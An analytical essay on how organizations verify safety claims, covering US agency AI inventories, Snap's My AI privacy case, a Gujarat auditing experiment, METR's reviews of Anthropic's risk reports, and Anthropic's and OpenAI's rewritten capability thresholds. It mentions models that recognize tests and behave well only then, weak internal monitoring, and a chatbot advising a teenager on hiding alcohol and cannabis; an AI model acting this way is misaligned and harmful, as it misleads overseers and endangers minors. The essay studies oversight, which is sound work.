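| Completed form | The department fills in every field of an impact assessment | It can describe a safeguard that nobody has tried |
| Internal test | The vendor reports a gap of 2 points | The vendor may have picked the patients or left out failures |
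| Outside review of documents | An independent expert examines the vendor's test report | The expert sees only what the vendor wrote down |
| Outside test with access | An independent team picks the patients, runs the tool and reads its logs | The team may want the vendor's next contract, or may test for the wrong fault |

The order is approximate, because an internal test that comes with all the raw data can be better evidence than a hurried visit from an outsider.

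### Federal inventory entries

For the April 2026 deadline, the public evidence that US agencies had carried out the minimum practices consisted mostly of statements and completed forms. NASA's statement and form conflicted. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but NASA reported in its inventory that monitoring protocols were still in progress and the independent review was incomplete. The inventory form was more informative because it covered each safeguard separately, and NASA deserves credit for answering it candidly. The entry doesn't show whether the unfinished review mattered, since a reviewer might have found nothing wrong or might have wanted the system switched off.

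The General Services Administration said it had not had to end any AI use for non-compliance. This is even weaker evidence, because an agency that had never checked its systems could truthfully say the same.

Homeland Security's "not applicable" for appeals against Answer Engine, the airport screening tool, is harder to interpret. OMB requires an appeal process only where appropriate, so the answer could be right if, for example, the tool only helps staff look up procedures, but the department did not explain it. One sentence on what a wrongly stopped traveller can do would have been much better evidence. Haste is a poor excuse for the omission, since the tool went live on 11 June, almost ten weeks after the deadline. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that several people seemed to be checking the inventory in different ways, "yet both signing off on it." If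 they applied different standards, their signatures are weak evidence.

Customs and Border Protection and ICE erased their safeguard answers for the identity and licence plate tools, leaving outsiders with no current answers to check against the facts. Outsiders noticed the deletions only because they could compare the July inventory with January's. OMB could easily prevent this problem by requiring agencies to keep old answers visible, with the date and reason for each change.

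ICE's entry for its interview translation tool named the vendor, the risks and the steps the agency had taken to reduce them. Bowman called it "what a good disclosure looks like." But ICE published the entry a year late, and it is only a completed form, which describes the risk of mistranslation without showing how often it happens.

### Snap's revised risk assessment

Sometimes the paperwork is itself a legal requirement. UK data protection law requires a company to assess the risks before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to endanger people's rights. Snap introduced a chatbot called My AI on its messaging app, Snapchat, in February 2023 and opened it to all users that April. Many of Snapchat's users are between 13 and 17. In October 2023, the ICO, Britain's privacy regulator, issued a preliminary enforcement notice because it had provisionally found that Snap had not adequately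 assessed My AI's risks, particularly to children. A final notice could have forced Snap to withdraw the chatbot from British users until it had done an adequate assessment.

Snap kept My AI running and submitted a revised assessment. In May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a penalty. It was satisfied that the new assessment complied with the law and that Snap had put appropriate mitigations in place.

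There is a good case that this was a real improvement. The suspected violation was a poor assessment, so a better one was the right remedy. Staff who must write down what could happen when a 13-year-old confides in a chatbot may notice dangers they had missed. The threat of withdrawal also gave Snap a reason to take the work seriously, and the ICO said it had looked at the mitigations as well as the document.

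The opposing view is that Snap mainly improved its documentation. Children had used My AI for about a year by the time the case closed, and the ICO did not publish a comparison of the chatbot's answers to them before and after the revision. Such a test would have been easy to run. In March 2023, a *Washington Post* columnist told My AI that he was 15 and planning a party, and it advised him on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis. That was before the investigation, and the ICO regulates the use of personal data, so dangerous advice is largely outside its remit. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission referred a complaint to the Justice Department about alleged harm to young users from My AI. The FTC gave few details, so the referral doesn't show whether the British remedy had failed.

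The case is best seen as a legitimate repair of a procedural fault. It is weak evidence that the chatbot became safer for children, because the ICO could have closed the file on the same grounds even if My AI's answers had not changed.

### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

Outside auditors don't solve the problem if they depend on the organization they audit. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Factories in the study described below hired and paid private auditing firms directly. The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost roughly 40,000 rupees to do properly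 at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly chose about half of the 473 factories subject to these audits in two industrial regions. For two years, those factories faced new rules:

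- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the factory.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

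Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, much as English hospitals' waiting times bunched just under four hours. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 6% of readings. The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). Most of the drop was at the dirtiest factories, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

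Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year. They reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment could not separate their effects. They argue that the changes support each other. Random checks alone, for example, would do little if an auditor still needed a reputation for leniency to win the next contract.

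The reform didn't increase the share of factories that submitted an audit, and about three in ten submitted none, whichever rules applied to them. Accurate reports probably reduced pollution only because factories expected the regulator to act on them. An AI gate without a default outcome could therefore lead to few repairs even if its auditors were excellent.

A health authority could copy the Gujarat arrangement by charging hospitals a fee, assigning the auditors itself and retesting a fifth of their results. Each auditor serves many clients, so one who falsifies ten reports, each with a 20% chance of a retest, has an 89% chance of facing at least one. If the authority had to catch hospitals individually, each would face only a 20% chance, far below the 58% needed in the earlier calculation to make an unsound downgrade unattractive. Retesting would be harder than in Gujarat, where an engineer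 can take another sample from the same chimney, because an AI auditor needs patient records to find out who turned out to need urgent care.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers produce most of the evidence about their own models, often with little internal auditing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of twelve developers a score of zero on internal auditor involvement. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports under its own framework and has let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, review several of them.

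Anthropic's August 2026 report covers February to July and is 186 pages long. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its automatic safety filters, which shows the limits of internal checking.

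The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely." Anthropic supports the claim about unknown misalignment with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. None is rated stronger than "unlikely" on its own.

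Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the model is safe. Four independent pieces would cut the chance of misalignment to about 0.1%. If one flaw could produce all four, they would count as only one piece, and the chance would be 3.6%. A model that recognizes tests and behaves well during them could distort several kinds of evidence at once. Anthropic lists this among its limitations and acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

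Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. They describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the review involved no outside testing. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions.

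METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan without being noticed is fairly safe whatever its aims. But this argument gets weaker as models become more capable, so a developer can't carry it over from one report to the next.

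Jurkovic and colleagues nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." The two judgments are compatible, because a reviewer can think a danger is unlikely and still think the evidence would have looked similar if the danger were likely. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The report was long and detailed, but it had the same weakness as the vendor's letter on that question.

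The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies can have good reasons to keep such examples secret, since an attacker could learn from them. But here the omissions made a safeguard look better than it was, and only readers of the internal version could have known.

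Anthropic appears not to have published a reply to these criticisms by early December. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) addresses the problem of access but came out five days before the review. In it, the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. The October reviewers started before this arrangement and did not benefit from it.

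### More access, less published evidence

Access had varied before. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, its own internal review and written answers, and let METR interview staff. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a single section of Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about models automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. As with Snap, improving the written argument would not by itself make any model safer.

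METR published the first results of its wider access on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could state its overall conclusions freely and describe what was missing. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

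Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and some don't. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. These ties don't show that METR softened its findings, and a reviewer out to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call the company's report far from adequate. But one critical report doesn't show that the arrangement is reliable, since an auditor in Gujarat could also have filed some honest reports under the old rules. The objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority is more serious because it applies however honest METR's staff are.

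In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) wants evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, considers companies' current safety claims too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly. Publication would let scientists who don't work for an AI company reach their own conclusions, and would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

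When the evidence must stay secret, a second evaluator could repeat part of the work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, so it can evidently give several organizations some access. But Anthropic selected them too. Copying the Gujarat reform would require someone other than Anthropic to choose the second evaluator, pay it from a common fund and guarantee its access even after an unwelcome finding.

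## How has Anthropic applied and rewritten its own capability thresholds?

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, which it has since revised eight times. One of its deadlines led the company to build safeguards against biological weapons that it might otherwise have delayed. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when safeguards were late. That November, it declared that it had met a threshold it had redefined three times that year, and the declaration did not require it to stop anything.

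### How a threshold became a deadline

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The safeguards came in sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the basic set, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

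The deadline for meeting ASL-3 was a capability threshold rather than a calendar date. For weapons, the threshold was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each more capable model brought the deadline closer, and Anthropic could postpone it only by slowing its own work.

Anthropic also had to show that a model was well below the threshold. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready by then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If that wasn't possible, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It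 would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place. The company expected that it would rarely have to go that far.

Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

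The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. They also proposed changes to the policy, which the board approved after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. So if a safeguard was going to be late or expensive, the company had three options other than building it or pausing:

- Judge the threshold uncrossed. The rule stays the same, and anyone with the test results can dispute the judgment.
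- Narrow the safeguard. The threshold stays the same, but less protection counts as enough.
- Rewrite the policy. The company changes the threshold, or what has to happen when a model reaches it.

Any of these can be justified, since a model may really be below the threshold and a rule written in 2023 may turn out to be bad. But at Anthropic the officials who apply the test also draft its replacement, whereas a hospital department that wanted a looser test for its triage tool would have to persuade the safety committee.

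### Three days late in 2024

Version 1.0 called for a round of tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) recorded in a log of changes to the policy that one round had finished three days late. Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said it made the change because the extra days had produced better tests and the three-month schedule had made teams test often instead of improving their methods.

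Doubling the interval was a generous response to an overrun of about 3%, although it probably didn't add much risk. Anthropic also had to retest after a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure of computing power that accounts for better algorithms. The interval therefore mattered mainly for improvements made after a model's main training. Anthropic informally estimates that these are equivalent to tripling computing power each year, or multiplying it by about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six.

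The same log lists three other shortfalls. Anthropic had replaced its autonomy tests without updating the policy. Some evaluations left out basic techniques that improve a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy required. Version 2.0 replaced that margin with informal forecasts because nobody could predict capabilities precisely enough to measure it.

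Outsiders would probably not have discovered any of these lapses, so Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. However, it addressed the lapses involving the interval and the margin by relaxing the rules. Version 2.0 also made the policy stricter in one important way, by introducing the burden of proof. Under version 1.0, a model could pass by failing a fixed list of dangerous tasks, even if the list had missed something.

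### What the ASL-3 deadline produced

The burden of proof had its largest effect in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the relevant models. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing a test of biological knowledge doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. In such cases it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

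Anthropic had published a non-binding plan for them in October 2024, seven months before it activated them. It had four layers:

1. Access controls. Most people get the standard safeguards, while Anthropic vets organizations that need looser ones, for example for safety testing.
2. Classifiers. Separate AI models check each request, and check Claude's answer while Claude is still writing it, so that they can stop a dangerous reply partway through.
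3. Slower monitoring. A small, cheap model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model for closer analysis.
4. Rapid response. When someone finds a jailbreak, a way of talking the model past its safeguards, staff retrain the classifiers or change the model's instructions.

Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers. This is the company's own assessment, and we can't observe what it would have done without a deadline, but the claim is plausible. Classifiers cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate questions, which gives a company in a commercial race a reason to delay them. They also need cooperation from teams with other priorities, which is easier to get when the company has publicly made the classifiers a condition of its next release.

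Some other developers have since added similar classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic may have influenced them, or the industry may have been going to adopt them anyway. Building a filter doesn't guarantee that it keeps working, as the unnoticed gap in one of Anthropic's filters showed.

### The insider exclusion

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed what ASL-3 security had to achieve. All of the company's models were still under ASL-2 at the time, and it activated ASL-3 later that month.

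Before version 2.2, the only insiders Anthropic had explicitly excluded from the threats ASL-3 had to guard against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have access to the systems that process model weights or can request it for a limited time. This group includes the employees best placed to steal a model. ASL-3 still had to guard against employees without such access, criminals, corporate spies and less targeted state hacking.

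The reason Anthropic gave in the policy's changelog is that the weapons threshold concerns large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft. By this reasoning, the few employees capable of stealing the weights make little difference to the risk. This is reasonable if theft by an insider is very unlikely. But a thief could post the weights online without any classifiers, and Anthropic could never get them back. The company did not publish an estimate of either probability.

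The same kinds of evidence help to distinguish an honest reclassification from an evasion here. The timing looks bad, and the reason Anthropic gave was equally true on 31 March 2025, when version 2.1 took effect with the wider protection and the same weapons threshold. Anthropic called the change a minor revision and did not explain why it had required the wider protection six weeks earlier. However, it published the new text with the changes marked.

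People who need the weights for their work are also much harder to stop than outsiders, and Anthropic may have realized that it couldn't stop them by the time ASL-3 was due. If so, it could have kept the stricter standard and disclosed a temporary exception with a plan for closing the gap. Instead, it made the gap permanent, which allowed it to count ASL-3 as met.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

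The policy also had thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The first, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, Anthropic would need ASL-3 security, which was already active, and an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models that pursue the wrong goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels.

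On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like." It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had promised such a report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to rely entirely on those subjective assessments.

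Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold, and it did not change the rule. That judgment is still hard to reconcile with the burden of proof. In 2025, when the company could not rule out that a model had crossed the weapons threshold, it acted as though the model had. With Opus 4.6, it admitted that ruling out the threshold was getting harder but did not take the same precaution. The two decisions are consistent only if the evidence about AI research was clearer than the evidence about biology, which Anthropic's own description makes doubtful.

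The decision probably had little effect on safety in the short term, because the sabotage report covered much of what an affirmative case would have. But declaring AI R&D-4 crossed would also have obliged Anthropic to show that the model was well below the next threshold, AI R&D-5. AI R&D-5 required, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop states from stealing the weights, and Anthropic was far from having a plan to achieve that on its own.

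### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision. Staff had been arguing for a rewrite since early 2025, so that decision can't have been what prompted it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, set out the main changes:

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are late | Interim measures, then withdrawal and a pause in training | No commitment to pause; the company explains its decision to proceed |
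| Next AI research threshold | Automating an entry-level researcher | Packing two years of AI progress into one |
| Due at that threshold | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case | Work towards published safety goals |
| Security against state-level thieves | Required at a later threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Effect of competitors | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival lacked them | Anthropic raises its safeguards if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |

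Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and committed to maintaining them whatever its competitors do. It also added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from the company's models, including some that it uses only internally. The roadmap lists safety goals that are not "hard commitments," though Anthropic publicly grades itself on them.

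The last row of the table matters most. Anthropic now starts with weaker future safeguards and needs a reason to strengthen them, whereas under the old policy it started with strong ones and needed a reason to weaken them. It has promised to delay development if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level is controlling the risks better. It will seldom have such evidence about companies that keep their work secret, and without it, Anthropic can continue development.

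### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic rewrote its thresholds partly because tests did not clearly show whether a model was dangerous. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Ambiguous results persuade few people, especially when governments are more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

A second reason was that other companies would not stop. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a problem for any voluntary deadline. But the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen." The company removed the pause because it expected that it would eventually need to.

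Anthropic also thought that one company might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cites a RAND report that found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have solved this by defining the future safety levels to be easy to meet, which would have been what McBarnet calls creative compliance. It rejected that option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

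The remaining argument is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a high threshold crossed, since doing so could have forced it into very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund explain that this incentive could have misled everyone else about the danger. They refer readers to Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, for a fuller account. The hospital in the earlier calculation faces the same temptation when a failed test would mean switching off its triage tool, but an outside auditor can penalize it for a false label. Anthropic had no outside authority to do that, so it made the consequences of an honest declaration less severe.

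These reasons suggest that a self-imposed deadline is likely to work when the goal is hard but possible to reach, like ASL-3, which the company achieved. When nobody knows how to reach the goal, staff can gamble on long shots, make small improvements and hope the deadline never comes, or find reasons why the threshold doesn't apply yet. More pressure won't help them, just as a larger penalty won't help a hospital with no data scientists repair its triage tool.

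The Roadmap is meant to set ambitious but achievable goals, and the early results fit that description, though Anthropic assesses its own progress. In February 2026, it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding them. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Because Anthropic also chooses the goals it has to meet, some can be easy. One was only to launch some ambitious security research projects, which it had done by 2 April.

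### A broken promise?

Critics of version 3.0 complained that Anthropic had presented the pause as binding and then abandoned it. Williams and Freund report that many people had understood it as a firm commitment, and fault Anthropic for not correcting them. In Anthropic's defence, the exception had always been in the policy, though it was much narrower at first. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened this to cover any developer that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk.

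Even the broader exception doesn't fully resolve the complaint. It let Anthropic lower a safeguard if a rival had created a serious danger, and required the company to say so publicly and lobby for regulation. Anthropic replaced the commitment without invoking the exception, when by its own account no such situation had occurred. "Broken promise" is too strong, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, but people who relied on the pause lost a commitment that still applied.

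Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive as they studied it, but they think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have credibly warned the rest of the world, and that a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk but defends the release will not have the same effect. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework."

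In favour, they argue that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. If so, it could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and later used the exception, or dropped it openly. Using the exception would have rewarded the company for arguing that it was adding little to the danger. They prefer honesty about the constraints to a commitment that nobody will follow. They also point out that Anthropic could have made more promises that were within its power to keep, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing the most capable models.

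Their judgment depends heavily on predicting that Anthropic wouldn't have paused. A pause might have been as unacceptable to Anthropic as a rail shutdown was to Congress. Yet the company built ASL-3 under the threat of a pause, even though that threat was doubtful. A deadline can speed up work even if people only half believe in the consequence, because missing it would still be embarrassing. Without the threat of a pause, most of the remaining pressure to meet a deadline comes from that embarrassment.

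### Redefining the AI research threshold

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times in less than five months. Version 3.2, in April 2026, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold now depends on whether AI could replace the scarce specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

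Versions 3.1 and 3.4 changed the threshold for AI research. The threshold is based on a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of $g$ each year, doubling the pace means growth of $g^2$. Version 2.2 had used a similar test for AI R&D-5. It estimated $g = 35$ for 2018 to 2024 and rounded the resulting threshold of $35^2$ to 1,000. Version 3.4 gives the example of $g = 9$, which makes the threshold 81.

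In April, version 3.1 clarified that the pace of progress itself must double. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. In July, Anthropic specified in version 3.4 that using AI to restore an earlier pace would not count. For example, if growth would have slowed from a factor of 9 a year to 3 without help from AI, and AI tools bring it back to 9, the tools have doubled the speed of progress compared with what it would have been, since $3^2 = 9$, but the overall pace is no faster than it used to be.

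There is a sensible reason for this, since the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and progress in this example is steady. But both changes ruled out interpretations under which Anthropic would have crossed the threshold sooner, at a time when its models were getting close. Anthropic described the April revision as mostly a clarification, and said in July that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize." Even if progress is steady, a company that depends on AI for most of its research has a problem, because its staff may no longer understand the work well enough to check it. The policy addresses part of that risk under a separate heading, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

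Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a Risk Report, but lets it show the full text to fewer staff. Previously, everyone with regular clearance received it. Now at least 200 employees must receive it, and the others get a version with some redactions. This is a loss because employees are among the few people who could notice that a report is misleading, although Anthropic has a fair argument that a growing company can't safely share its most sensitive information with everyone.

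### Meeting the threshold in November

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the AI research threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic based the determination on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

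Counting expectations makes sense when a deadline is triggered by an event. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them may prepare its safeguards too late. Anthropic warned in its first prospectus, on 26 October, that it might identify an acceleration only afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened.

Some outsiders had reached the same conclusion slightly earlier. In August Anthropic had reported a less than twofold acceleration, but METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. The day before the filing, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further and wrote that it looked "already crossed". According to Zinner, however, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic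 leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by mid-July.

Under version 3.4, the declaration calls for work that Anthropic had already planned. This includes keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for threats, examining its models for bad tendencies, and pursuing the security research. The industry-wide recommendations are far more demanding. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic repeats that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

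External review of the Risk Report becomes mandatory if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold. Since Anthropic based its determination on future models, it could argue that no current model triggers this requirement. The practical difference is small for now, because Anthropic already voluntarily lets METR review its reports.

The declaration partly supports the argument about incentives. Under version 2.2, a projected doubling of progress would have required security that Anthropic did not know how to build, so the company would have had a strong incentive to doubt the projection. In November, it could declare a similar threshold met without delaying any model. There are other explanations. The evidence of acceleration was stronger than it had been in February, and Anthropic's lawyers may have insisted on the declaration because investors can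 sue a company that leaves important facts out of a prospectus.

An honest declaration is more useful to governments than a denial but, like an accurate audit in Gujarat, it makes people safer only if someone acts on it. Anthropic's declaration attracted criticism. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a brief on a Swedish news site, reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

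Outsiders can't yet judge whether the determination was right. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expects from them, and Zinner notes that Anthropic's forecasts were among the material the company stopped METR from publishing. Version 3.4 was still the current policy on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). In its next Risk Report, due by February 2027, Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed the relevant thresholds and whether its safeguards meet the standards it recommends to everyone else.

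## How have OpenAI and other frontier labs applied and rewritten their capability thresholds?

After Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, OpenAI still had a promise to "halt further development" of any model that became dangerous enough. That August, it had to apply the promise to a model called Astra. OpenAI paused some of the work, strengthened its safeguards and released Astra 27 days after its first public warning. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have thresholds, but there is less public evidence of how they apply them.

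### High and Critical

OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The rewritten version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model is High if it significantly worsens an existing danger of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it could create a new kind of danger. The cybersecurity thresholds are:

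| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Due before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
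| Due inside OpenAI | Strong security, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI can postpone the misuse safeguards for a High model by keeping it in-house. That doesn't work for a Critical model, because someone could steal it, or it could do damage itself, before any customer had used it.

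In 2025 OpenAI gave examples of suitable safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. It expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. It also did not quantify "sufficiently minimize." *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, preferred the new structure to the old one but criticized OpenAI for not saying how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

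The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can act without the group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the people who apply the test can also rewrite it, as at Anthropic.

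### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

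There is a sensible argument for loosening safeguards after a rival releases an unguarded model. If anyone can already use a model with the same abilities, OpenAI's refusals inconvenience its customers and protect few people. But the condition about overall risk gets easier to meet as the rival's release gets more dangerous. Suppose a rival's model creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe each year, and loosening OpenAI's safeguards would raise that to 10.5%. OpenAI could call the increase small, although half a percentage point would be an alarming risk on its own. If four companies each reasoned this way, they would together add two percentage points.

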